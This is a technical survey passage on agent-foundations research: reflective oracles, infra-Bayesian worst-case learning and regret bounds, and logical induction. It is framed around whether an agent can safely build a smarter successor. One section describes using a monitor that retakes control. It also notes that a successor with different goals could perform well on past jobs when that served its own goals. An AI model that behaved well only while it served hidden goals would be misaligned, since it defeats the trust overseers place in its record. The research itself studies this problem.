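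Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give a precise definition. Let 𝒫 be a class of strategies. Write σᵢ for the environment that player *i* actually faces, which is the game together with the other players' strategies, and ξᵢ for that player's beliefs about its environment. The class contains a grain of truth if, for every player and every choice of the others' strategies from 𝒫,

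$$\sigma_i \ll \xi_i \quad\text{and}\quad \pi^*_{\xi_i} \in \mathcal{P}$$

The first condition means that the player's beliefs give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in the real environment. The second means that some best response to those beliefs is in the class. A player in the class can therefore face others who reason as it does without having ruled them out in advance.

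Small classes can satisfy both conditions. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round to cooperate or defect. Each does better in a given round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One small class contains the strategies that cooperate up to some round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. Once either player has defected, an opponent from this class defects in every later round, so cooperating again gains nothing. A best response is therefore to cooperate up to some round and then defect forever, which is also a strategy in the class.

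Larger classes tend to break the second condition. Suppose 𝒫 contains every strategy that a computer program can carry out. A belief that gives some probability to each of them is not computable, and in general the best response to it isn't either, so that response falls outside 𝒫. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, any program that predicts its opponent with certainty loses to an opponent that runs the same program and does the reverse.

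Reflective oracles remove this obstacle by randomising. A program can ask the oracle whether some program, given some input, outputs 1 with a probability above *p*, and that program may consult the oracle too. For programs that always halt, the oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. Consider a program that asks whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would say yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below one half, the oracle would say no and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half, and the oracle must answer yes or no with equal probability.

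In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used such an oracle to build a class containing every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. A program with the same oracle can compute both a belief spread over the whole class and a best response to that belief, so the best response is also in the class. The 2025 paper, which Leike and Taylor co-wrote, acknowledges that the 2016 paper did not state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly. The 2016 paper concentrated on players who don't know which game they are in and who use Thompson sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acting as if it were true.

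Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with suitable beliefs who repeat a known game forever converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing only their own strategy. In an unknown game, players using Thompson sampling also converge to one. The result for known games is surprising because in many games, including matching pennies, every equilibrium requires players to randomise, and a Bayesian player never expects to gain by randomising.

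All the strategies are also limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge on the right answer, although nobody can tell how close the latest one is. Later in 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extended the approach to agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agents themselves. These agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, which changes how they treat similar agents and makes cooperation between them possible.

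Kosoy objects that all the agents must share one oracle, and a coordination game shows why this matters. Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin, and both win if the sides match. Each asks the oracle whether the other will show heads with a probability above one half, and shows heads if the answer is yes and tails otherwise. One possible oracle makes both always show heads, another makes both always show tails, and a third makes both choose at random. If Alice consults the first and Bob the second, they never match, although each is certain every time that they will. Repeating the game may not help, because Alice's hypothesis class contains programs that use her oracle but may not contain programs that use Bob's.

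Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a commonly known solution to the players' circular beliefs. Conventional game theory often makes a similar assumption when it starts with players who already expect a particular equilibrium, so the oracle is no worse as a tool for studying which beliefs can be consistent. It is less convincing as an account of how agents that different people designed separately could come to understand one another.

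The oracle also does not help with a smarter successor. It lets a parent ask how likely its successor is to take any given action in any situation, which the Vingean principle rules out when the successor is smarter. The parent can do this only because both have unlimited computing power and the same oracle, so neither is smarter than the other.

### Leaving part of the world open

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism drops the requirement that a hypothesis assign a probability to everything. An incomplete model fixes some features of the environment and leaves the rest open. Formally, it is a set M containing every environment that has the fixed features. The value of a policy under the model is its value in the worst of those environments:

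$$V_\gamma(M,\pi) = \min_{\mu\in M} V_\gamma(\mu,\pi)$$

The agent picks the policy for which this worst-case value is highest. One can picture an opponent, whom Kosoy and Appel call Murphy, who knows the policy and chooses the worst environment that M allows. (If M is infinite, there may be no single worst environment, and the minimum becomes the greatest lower bound.)

Suppose an agent guesses each bit in an endless sequence and scores a point for every correct guess. Each even-numbered bit is 1 with probability 0.9, whatever came before. The odd-numbered bits come from a program too complex for the agent to model. The incomplete model is the set of all environments in which the even-numbered bits behave as described and the odd-numbered bits follow any rule.

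On the even bits, the agent should always guess 1, which is right 90% of the time. On the odd bits, it can toss a fair coin for each guess, which is right half the time whatever bit the program produces. The agent's average score is therefore (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70 in every environment in the set. The table compares this policy with two others that also guess 1 on the even bits.

| Rule for the odd bits | Odd bits all 1 | Odd bits all 0 | Odd bits alternate | Worst case over the whole set |
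|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Repeat the previous odd bit | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

No policy can guarantee more than 0.70. If the agent guesses 1 on an odd bit with probability *q*, Murphy can make the bit 0 when *q* is above one half and 1 when it is below, so the chance of a correct guess is at most one half. The guarantee requires the program to choose its bit without seeing the coin. If the program could read the agent's random-number generator, it could make every odd guess wrong, and the score would fall to 0.45.

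An agent that believed the odd bits to be fair coin tosses could also score 0.70 by guessing at random, but it would respond to some bets differently from the worst-case agent. Suppose a bet wins 21 coins if the next odd bit is 1 and loses 20 if it is 0. The agent that believes the bits are fair accepts, expecting to gain half a coin. The worst-case agent declines, because its model allows the bit to be 0 and it could therefore lose 20 coins.

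The model takes two sentences to state, but the set contains sequences from programs of any size, including programs that simulate the agent. So an agent can hold a true hypothesis about a world it could not simulate. It can find its best policy without running any of those programs, because it only needs to know how badly each possible guess could do against them. This addresses Kosoy's difficulty because the hypothesis is simpler than the agent, even though the environments it covers may not be.

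The drawback is that the agent can be too cautious. If the odd bits do alternate, the coin-tosser scores 0.70 where a simple rule would score 0.95. An agent can recover some of the difference by starting with several incomplete models, some more specific than others, and learning which of them hold. Regret bounds for such agents measure how well this works. A model that allows every possible environment is useless, because Murphy can then hold every policy to a reward of zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer one policy to another.

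### From guessing bits to building a successor

A successor's behaviour can take the place of the odd bits. The parent writes down what it knows about the successor and leaves the rest open. Building the successor then has a worst-case value of at least *v* exactly when

$$\forall \mu\in M:\; V_\gamma(\mu,\pi) \ge v$$

where π is the policy of building it. The successor's actions again appear only inside a quantifier, as the Vingean rule requires, and the parent never has to predict them. Löb's theorem does not block this step either, because the parent is not claiming that whatever the successor proves is true.

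The usefulness of the result depends on what went into M. Suppose a parent can run a chemical plant at a value of 0.6, and a successor could run it at 0.9. The parent knows only that mechanical stops limit how far the successor can open the valves, and that within those limits the plant's value lies between 0.2 and 0.9. The worst-case value of building the successor is 0.2, so the parent runs the plant itself. The successor's greater intelligence makes no difference, because the parent has no information about how the successor will use it. If the parent can add a monitor that takes back control whenever performance drops, and this guarantees a value of at least 0.65 whatever the successor does, the parent will build the successor, even if the successor's goals are quite different from its own.

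That is a sound reason for building the successor, but the logicians wanted a different one. The proof-based parent relied on how the successor chose its actions. If the Löbian obstacle had not blocked it, this reasoning would have covered situations that neither agent had met, without any monitor. Deep Blue's programmers could reason this way on a smaller scale. They believed that the machine was trying to win, and this belief applied to positions that no one had ever played, whereas a bound based on its past results against grandmasters would cover only opponents of the same kind.

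The definition allows a parent to put goals into the model. For example, M could be the set of environments in which the successor acts to advance the parent's goal. It is harder to justify the belief that the real successor acts this way. If the parent tries to do so by reasoning about the successor's program, it faces the same logical work as before, including the Löbian step when the successor reasons as the parent does. Logical induction, a method of learning to estimate whether mathematical statements are true, might justify the belief without a proof.

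The parent could instead rely on the successor's record. After a thousand well-executed jobs, it might adopt a model in which the successor always performs well. But a successor with different goals from the parent's could have done those jobs equally well if that served its goals. The record therefore supports the model only for jobs where both sets of goals call for the same behaviour, and the parent may not know which jobs those are.

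## Regret bounds when no hypothesis is fully true

An agent that plans for the worst case within an incomplete model still has to find out which of its models hold. Infra-Bayesianism compares it with an agent that knew this from the start. The infra-Bayesian regret of a policy π on a model M is

$$R_\gamma(M,\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_\gamma(M,\pi') - V_\gamma(M,\pi)$$

where V_γ(M,π) is again the policy's worst-case value. The first term is the best guarantee available to someone who knows that M holds, and the second is the guarantee that the learner's own policy provides. If M contains a single environment, this is ordinary regret. The 2018 definition of learnability carries over, with H now a class of incomplete models:

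$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1} R_\gamma(M,\pi_\gamma) = 0 \quad\text{for every } M \in H$$

Suppose slot machine A pays a coin with a probability that may change every round but stays between 0.4 and 0.9, while machine B always pays with probability 0.5. A player who knows only this and prepares for the worst plays B. If A pays 80% of the time, the player earns about 500 coins in 1,000 rounds instead of about 800. The player still has no infra-Bayesian regret on this model.

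A richer class narrows the difference. The model in which A pays between 70% and 90% of the time is also true, so if the class contains it, a learner with low regret on it must earn about 700 coins. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that this holds generally. A learner with low regret on every model in its class earns at least about as much as the best guarantee that any true model offers.

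### Infradistributions and the game against Murphy

People often treat unknown odds in this cautious way. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), illustrates this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people value a bet that pays $100 on red from the second urn the same as one that pays $100 on black, but value both below the same bets on the first urn. No single probability of red explains this, because the two bets on the second urn would then be worth $100 in total, the same as the two on the first. The set of probabilities of red from 0.4 to 0.6 does explain it, because each bet on the second urn is then worth $40 in the worst case, against $50 for each bet on the first.

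Such a set of probability distributions is a credal set if it is closed and convex. Convexity means that it contains every mixture of its members. Adding these mixtures does not change the minimum expected reward, because a mixture's expected reward lies between those of its parts.

An infradistribution generalises the credal set. Each member is a pair (m, b), where m is a probability distribution multiplied by some non-negative number and b is a fixed non-negative amount of reward. The value of a reward function f is the lowest total that any pair gives:

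$$\mathbb{E}[f] = \min_{(m,b)} \left( \int f\,dm + b \right)$$

For example, a fair coin scaled by 0.5, together with b = 0.3, assigns a total of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.55 to a bet that pays 1 on heads. The whole set is scaled so that a reward that is always 0 has value 0 and a reward that is always 1 has value 1. A credal set is the special case in which every m is an ordinary probability distribution and every b is zero. After the agent observes something, Kosoy and Appel's update rule uses the scale factors and the b terms to track how likely each environment made the observation and how much reward was at stake in the events that did not happen. The regret bounds proved so far apply only to credal sets.

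One can read the learning problem as a repeated game. In each round the learner chooses an action, Murphy chooses a distribution from the set that the true model assigns to that action, and chance draws an outcome from the distribution. Murphy sees the action before moving, but the learner can still randomise by treating "toss a coin, then guess" as a single action. Unlike a player in an ordinary game, the learner does not know which sets Murphy is choosing from. Murphy can also exploit the learning process, for instance by choosing favourable distributions for a while so that the learner draws a false conclusion. Kosoy stresses that Murphy need not be a real agent. Murphy represents caution about uncertainty that one cannot express as a probability.

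### Bounds for bandits

Exp3, a standard algorithm for bandits whose payoffs an adversary chooses, already solves the problem when there are few actions. Suppose the true model guarantees that always taking the best action earns at least V* a round on average, whatever Murphy does. With A actions and T rounds, Exp3 earns at most roughly √(AT) less in total than the best fixed action would have, so its infra-Bayesian regret is no larger than that. But Exp3 learns nothing about how the actions are related. Kosoy has dismissed this route as blind trial and error, because the purpose of a hypothesis is to let the agent exploit regularities in the world. If each action is a complete plan for a long stretch of behaviour, A is so large that the bound is too weak to be useful in any realistic time.

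Her thesis therefore considers bandits with infinitely many actions and hypotheses that link the actions. One example is a city with a road from a residential district to the beach, another from the same district to the cinema, and a third that crosses both. Every day the learner sets the timing of the traffic lights and counts the trips on each road. The average number of trips on the crossing road is fixed but unknown, and so is the average combined number of trips to the beach and the cinema. How that total splits between the two depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. The learner only has to estimate the two averages. It can then choose the timings that minimize waiting times under the worst possible split, without predicting the actual one.

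In the general setting, an outcome y is a point in a fixed convex set. For each action x, a hypothesis θ requires the average outcome to satisfy a system of equations

$$F(x,\theta,y) = 0$$

where F is linear in θ and linear in y. Murphy may use any distribution whose average satisfies the equations. The reward must be convex in y and must not change faster than y does.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what Murphy does under it. It keeps a set of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out, picks the one with the highest worst-case value, and repeats that hypothesis's best action. If the average outcome satisfies the hypothesis's equations, the reward is at least what the hypothesis guarantees. That is no less than the guarantee of the true hypothesis, so the learner has no regret. If the average outcome violates the equations, the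 learner can rule out a substantial part of its set. Because the hypotheses lie in a space with few dimensions, this can happen only a limited number of times. After N rounds, the expected regret is at most

$$\tilde{O}\left(R\,S^{-1}D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt{N} + D_Z^2\,C\right)$$

where Õ hides constants and logarithms, D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, D_W is the number of equations and C is the range of the reward. R measures how large the equations' coefficients can get on a common scale. S measures the angle at which the solutions of the equations cut the edge of the set of outcomes. When they barely graze the edge, S is close to zero, and a small error about the equations can greatly change what Murphy is able to do.

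The bound grows as √N, so a hundred times as many rounds makes the bound on regret per round about ten times smaller. In problems with a positive gap, the bound grows only as ln N. In such problems, whenever an over-optimistic hypothesis recommends a bad action, its predictions for that action are at least a fixed distance from every average outcome that the truth allows.

The thesis also proves that any bound in these terms must grow with D_Z, 1/S and R. One of its examples shows why the hypotheses consist of equations. When the hypotheses say only that the average outcome lies on one side of a boundary, the regret can grow at least as fast as N^((D − 3)/(D − 1)), where D is the dimension of the space of actions. The exponent is 0.8 for D = 11 and 0.98 for D = 101, so in high dimensions the learner improves very slowly. Much of what a parent knows about a successor is a one-sided limit,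 such as "the plant's value never falls below 0.2", and the theorem for linear bandits does not apply to such limits. Exp3 still covers a parent with few options, and some one-sided models are learnable when there are finitely many states and actions.

### From single choices to episodes

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to any problem in which the learner repeatedly chooses an action and observes an outcome. An action may be a whole plan for an episode of many steps. They split the learner into a forecaster, which predicts the outcome of every action, and a decision rule, which uses the forecast.

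The forecaster works like a prediction market, an idea that comes partly from work on logical induction. Each model in the class has a bettor, who profits when the model is true and the market's forecast lies outside the model's set of distributions. The algorithm sets the prices so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A bettor with a true model therefore cannot keep winning, and the forecast has to move close to the true model's set. One more bettor profits when the market overestimates the reward. Without it, the market could keep predicting 0.9 for an arm whose reward is always 0.8, as long as the true model guaranteed only "at least 0.7". The forecaster's total error grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, much as in Bayesian updating.

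The decision rule depends on a number that measures how hard the problem is, the decision-estimation coefficient. For a given precision ε, it is roughly the regret that a learner may have to accept on models that its observations cannot yet distinguish from its forecast. When models are sets, the relevant distance from a forecast Ψ to a model Φ is one-sided:

$$D(\Psi\to\Phi) = \max_{\mu\in\Psi}\,\min_{\nu\in\Phi} D(\mu,\nu)$$

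This is small when the forecast lies almost inside the model's set, even if the set is much larger than the forecast. A vague model is therefore hard to refute, and the learner has to do well on it for longer.

If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and a good enough forecaster exists, regret grows more slowly than T. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm has regret bounded by a power of T with an exponent below 1. The theory does not always give an exact growth rate. For a coefficient proportional to √ε, leaving aside the regret that forecasting adds, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2).

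The framework reduces the factor D_Z² in the thesis's bound to D_Z. It also covers a simple kind of reinforcement learning. A robust Markov decision process has a finite number of states, and in each state the learner's action determines a set of distributions over the next state and reward, from which Murphy chooses. Learning one amounts to playing an unknown Markov game, in which an opponent influences what happens next. Tian and co-authors studied such games in 2020. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, their regret bound was Õ(H²S^(1/3)A^(1/3)T^(2/3)). Appel and Kosoy obtain

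$$\tilde{O}\left(H\sqrt{S^3 A T}\right)$$

when the rewards are scaled so that, under at least one behaviour open to Murphy, an episode pays at most 1 on average. The difference in scaling accounts for one factor of H in the older bound. The new bound grows more slowly with T but faster with S. With the scaling corrected and constants and logarithms ignored, it becomes the smaller of the two only after about S⁷A episodes, which is 50 million for 10 states and 5 actions.

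Both results measure regret against the best worst-case value. Measuring it against the best policy in hindsight would be more ambitious, but in some robust decision processes that regret must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies pure prediction. The true hypothesis allows several labels for each case, and the learner answers with a set of labels. The answer is correct if it includes the label that occurs and no label that the hypothesis rules out. Suppose the true hypothesis is that a customer orders tea or coffee in the morning. "Tea or coffee" is then always correct, "tea" is wrong whenever the customer orders coffee, and "tea, coffee or soup" is always wrong, so the learner can't avoid mistakes by listing every label. For every class of hypotheses, the lowest achievable number of mistakes in N rounds is either constant, proportional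 to √N or proportional to N, up to logarithmic factors. Classes for which it is proportional to N are essentially impossible to learn.

### Computing cost and missing bounds

Learnability in the limit does not limit how long the learner takes to compute its next action. Requiring every action to be quick to compute would not be enough, because a slow learner can postpone its heavy calculations until enough rounds have passed for them to count as quick relative to the amount of data, and its regret per round still goes to zero. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, therefore require an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds T, and whose regret grows no faster than T raised to a fixed power below 1.

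They found such an algorithm for a special case of the linear bandits in Kosoy's thesis. The actions and the outcomes each fill a ball in Euclidean space, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations whose solutions cut the ball of outcomes at no less than some minimum angle. The learner starts by treating almost nothing as possible for Murphy, which makes the actions look good. It plays the action that looks best and compares the average outcome with what it had treated as possible. If the two differ too much, it adds the new direction to those it treats as possible for Murphy. This happens only about log T times in T rounds. The learner never has to learn the directions that Murphy never uses, since they don't reduce its reward.

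A first version of the algorithm, which played each action for a fixed number of rounds, had regret of about T^(2/3). Letting the learner stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough reduces this to Õ(√T). Kosoy and Pathak credit that improvement to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which worked from their accumulated notes. No algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and require regret of order √T.

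Small changes to this setting make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. This seriously restricts where the efficient algorithm applies, since finite lists of outcomes are common. In one of the thesis's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's drugs each month and observes which of three symptoms appear, which gives eight possible outcomes. The efficient algorithm does not cover this example, though the proof does not show that the example is hard. The problem also becomes NP-hard when the actions form a general polytope, or when the equations depend on the action, the hypothesis and the outcome in a more complicated way.

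In all these cases, planning (finding the best action) is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. But a fast planning method would not always be enough, since Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy and learning is still hard.

| Setting | Growth of regret with T | Fast algorithm at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Few actions, any incomplete models | √T | Yes (Exp3) |
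| Linear equations, actions and outcomes filling balls | √T | Yes |
| Linear equations, finite list of outcomes | √T | None in general, unless P = NP |
| Finite table of states, episodes that restart | √T | Known only if the learner can see Murphy's moves |
| Finite number of hidden states, no restarts | Slower than T, rate unknown | Unknown |

The last row rests on Kosoy's theorem about models with hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does. Such models are learnable, but the theorem gives no rate. She has said that a good regret bound for models with hidden states probably exists, although nobody had proposed an algorithm that achieves one. The bounds for episodes assume that the learner sees the state and starts afresh each time, and they grow with the number of states. A robot in a house can't see the full state or start afresh, and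 it has an enormous number of possible states. The thesis calls for bounds that depend less on the number of states than on the number of features needed to describe them. Full reinforcement learning of this kind, with rich hypotheses and no restarts, still has no such bound.

### What the guarantee adds

Learning theorists had other guarantees for worlds outside the hypothesis class. Agnostic learning drops all assumptions about the world and compares the learner with the best policy on a fixed list. Kosoy and Pathak note that in bandit problems the regret then grows with the square root of the list's length, and that agnostic reinforcement learning usually needs an impractical amount of data. Other theorems add a penalty proportional to the distance between the real world and the nearest hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy object that these typically need a hypothesis that is nearly right in every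 state, whereas realistic approximations tend to fail outside particular regions. An incomplete model can leave the other regions unspecified.

David Matolcsi examined how much this helps in practice. In his main example, action X is free and action Y costs one coin. Observing a 1 costs ten coins, and observing a 0 costs nothing. The actions don't affect the observations, so the agent should always choose X. A foolish policy plays Y as long as the observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., and switches permanently to X at the first exception.

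Suppose first that each of the agent's hypotheses treats the observations as independent tosses of a particular coin. If the coin is fair, the alternating pattern soon breaks, and the foolish policy loses only two coins in total on average. Its regret is also negligible for a coin with any other bias. But if the observations really do alternate, the policy loses a coin every round forever.

Incomplete models of the same simple kind, which give a range for the probability of a 1 in every round, don't remove the problem. If the upper limit is well below 1, the pattern soon breaks, as before. If Murphy can produce a 1 in any round, it does more harm by always showing a 1, which loses the agent ten coins a round, than by alternating, which loses an average of five coins plus the one wasted on Y. The foolish policy therefore has the same worst case as a sensible one, and its regret is still negligible.

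Models with a few internal states can express "the observations alternate", and an agent with low regret on such a model cannot be foolish in this way. But the same foolishness is possible with a pattern that no such model produces. Matolcsi used the square-free numbers, which are not divisible by any square larger than 1. The observation is 1 in rounds whose number is square-free and 0 in all others, and the foolish policy plays Y for as long as this pattern continues.

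Incomplete models do better here than ordinary hypotheses. A machine with a few states can express the law "the observation is 0 in every round divisible by 4 or 9", which is true of this world. Under this law, Murphy can show a 1 in two thirds of the rounds, which costs a sensible agent 6.67 coins a round. If Murphy follows the square-free pattern instead, 1s appear in only about 60.8% of the rounds, but the foolish agent also pays for Y, so it loses 7.08 coins a round. The foolish policy therefore has a regret of at least 0.41 coins a round, and a learner with low regret on the law can't adopt it. But the law has to be fairly precise. If the agent knew only that the observation is 0 in rounds divisible by 4, a sensible agent would lose 7.5 coins a round in the worst case. Murphy would have no reason to use the square-free pattern, and the guarantee would not rule out the foolish policy.

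So the agent needs laws that approximate its world closely enough, but not an exact description. Matolcsi considered this a real but modest improvement and doubted that anyone would find a general account of which laws are detailed enough and still fit in a realistic agent. He also pointed out that some older methods perform better in partly predictable worlds than their regret bounds suggest. In 2011 Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that a version of Solomonoff induction, the predictor on which AIXI is based, eventually learns that every even-numbered bit is 0, even when no program can generate the odd-numbered ones. Whether it also learns that the even bits are 0 with probability 80% was still open when Matolcsi wrote.

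His other main objection concerns good luck. An agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. One day the rain stops and the agent finds a coin, and none of its models explains either event. The day is now better than the worst case under those models by more than a burn would worsen it. The agent could touch the stove and still get as much reward as its models guarantee, so a regret bound does not rule this out.

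Kosoy agreed that the bound allows this, but she thought that natural algorithms would not do it. An algorithm like IUCB acts on the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, so it touches the stove only if touching it is optimal under some plausible hypothesis. She also looked for a stronger requirement that would rule the behaviour out, but a small example made this difficult. Action *a* carries no loss and action *b* a loss of 0.1, while observation *p* carries no loss and observation *q* a loss of 1. An agent that knows nothing about how the observations arise should prepare for *q* in every round. "Always choose *a*" is then optimal, but so is "choose *a*, except after seeing *p*, when you choose *b*", because Murphy can cause the extra loss of 0.1 only by showing *p* instead of *q*, which gives up a loss of 1.

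The second policy, though it looks foolish, would be right if *b* made *p* more likely, so calling it a mistake requires assuming that the observations don't depend on the actions. Kosoy thought this assumption might work if Murphy could not see the agent's random choices, but hiding them would make it harder for the theory to represent a predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem. She suggested that an agent with rich enough hypotheses may have to touch the stove now and then, because it can never be certain that doing so has no hidden benefit.

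Matolcsi accepted that the problem might be unavoidable, but he distinguished it from ordinary exploration, because his agent has already been burned many times and an unrelated piece of luck weakens its guarantee. One proposed remedy adds laws of the form "the stove burns, and everything else loses at most *c* a round on average". Such a law needs an averaging period. If the period is a fixed number of rounds, a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually break the law. If the period is the agent's whole life, the law has to depend on the discount factor, and a class with laws like that may not be learnable. For example, under one such law the stove turns things to gold after 500 burns when γ = 0.999, after 5,000 when γ = 0.9999, and so on. Testing this law would use up about half of the agent's effective lifetime, however patient the agent is.

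## Learned beliefs about computations in place of proofs

In Matolcsi's examples, an agent learns laws about stoves and coins by watching them. But a parent deciding whether to build a successor may be able to read the successor's whole program, which determines what the successor will do on every input, and still not know what it will do, because working that out would take too long. The logicians wanted to settle such questions by proof, and Löb's theorem blocked the general proof they needed. An agent could instead learn what programs do, including its own, by forming expectations and correcting them when they turn out wrong. MIRI's researchers developed a theory of such learning, called logical induction, for a reasoner that has beliefs but does not act. Kosoy has sketched a theory for agents that have beliefs and also act.

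### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. On day *n* the reasoner posts a price ℙₙ(φ) between $0 and $1 for every sentence φ of a formal language, and must buy or sell at that price. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents expresses a probability of 70%. Meanwhile a slow deductive process publishes theorems. By day *n*, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano Arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. A good reasoner prices sentences accurately long before their proofs appear.

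Traders are programs that look for mistakes in the prices. On day *n*, each trader has time polynomial in *n* to write an order to buy or sell shares. The size of the order may depend on the prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price never turns a large purchase into a large sale.

Let Hₙ be everything the trader has after *n* days, both shares and cash. Nobody knows yet which sentences are true, so the definition values Hₙ in every "world" 𝕎 that fits the theorems Dₙ published so far. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that respects "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if the set

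$$\left\{\,\mathbb{W}(H_n) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ consistent with } D_n \right\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a finite amount and can make unlimited profits. Suppose the market sells "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for ever, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. The trader's worst position is a loss of $4.50 on day 9. From day 10 every share is certainly worth $1, so the profit grows by 50 cents a day without end.

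A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits. Traders can also exploit inconsistent prices on sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone, and the market sells φ at 20 cents and ψ at 30 cents. A trader who buys one of each pays 50 cents for a pair worth at least $1 in every remaining world, and can repeat the trade every day.

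Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. On day n, their algorithm merges the orders of a growing list of traders into one order, limiting what each trader can lose and giving less weight to traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the merged order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the orders vary continuously with the prices. The merged orders therefore gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar in total. If any single trader could exploit the market, the merged orders would gain without bound, so no trader can.

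Suppose a valve controller is a program that takes a very long time to run, and let φₙ be the sentence "on the *n*th test input, the controller keeps the valve shut". If every φₙ is a theorem and a fast program can list these sentences in order, then ℙₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as *n* grows. For large *n*, the inductor therefore gives the right answer a probability close to 1 on day *n*, even if the controller needs far longer than that to finish. Where the inductor finds no usable pattern, it learns frequencies. For example, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, it gives a probability of about 10% to "the *n*th digit of π is a 7".

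The inductor also comes to trust its own axioms to a limited extent. If they are consistent, then for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the inductor becomes nearly certain by day *n* that they give no proof of a contradiction with *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols. Its probability that they are consistent, with no limit on proof length, stays below 1 for ever, because the axioms can't prove their own consistency.

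All these guarantees concern whole sequences. A logical inductor would still be one if its prices on finitely many days were replaced with arbitrary ones. So if the controller opens the valve only on the millionth input, the criterion does not require the inductor to predict this.

### Trust in one's own later beliefs

On a later day the inductor has seen more theorems and thought for longer, so on day *n* it can't tell what it will conclude by then. The self-trust theorem describes how much weight it gives to those later conclusions. Take a function *f* that picks out a later day *f*(*n*) > *n* and is not too slow to compute (in time polynomial in *f*(*n*)). Take also a list of sentences φₙ and a list of small positive fractions δₙ, both of which a fast program can write down, and a list of fractions pₙ between 0 and 1 that a fast program can compute from the market's prices. Then

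$$\mathbb{E}_n\left[\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot I_n\right] \;\gtrsim\; p_n\cdot \mathbb{E}_n\left[I_n\right]$$

Here 𝔼ₙ is the expectation according to the prices on day *n*, and **1**(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Iₙ is a smoothed indicator of whether the later price ℙ_{f(n)}(φₙ) exceeds pₙ. It is 0 if that price is at most pₙ, 1 if it is at least pₙ + δₙ, and linear in between. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls below the right shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

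Suppose the inductor gives a 40% chance that the price of φₙ will be above 95 cents on the later day. By the theorem, it must then give a probability of at least about 0.38 to φₙ being both true and priced above 95 cents that day. Its current probability for φₙ, conditional on that later price, is therefore at least about 95%, although today's price for φₙ may be only 40 cents.

The proof-based parent lacked a very similar ability, because Löb's theorem kept it from inferring φ from "T proves φ" in general. The logical inductor can infer φₙ from "I will be confident of φₙ" while it still doubts φₙ. It gives up exactness to do this, as the probabilistic system of 2013 did, but unlike that system it is computable.

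A sentence about its own price shows why the indicator has to be smooth. Let φₙ be "on day *f*(*n*), the price of φₙ will be below 50 cents". On that day the price is so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will be on, and the inductor gives each side a probability of about one half. If the price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false by definition, and the inductor learns this. With a sharp threshold, the theorem would still require a probability of at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that φₙ is true and its price is at least 50 cents. The smooth indicator gives a price barely above 50 cents a weight close to zero, so both sides of the theorem's inequality are close to zero.

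The theorem holds only in the limit, so it is weakest for unlikely events. Suppose that on day *n* the left side can still fall short by 0.02, and that the inductor gives a 1% chance to the later price being above 95 cents. The theorem then requires a joint probability of at least 0.0095, but zero is within the error. The inductor could therefore completely distrust a conclusion of its later self that it now finds very surprising, and a smarter successor is useful partly because it reaches such conclusions.

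### The attempt to tile logical inductors

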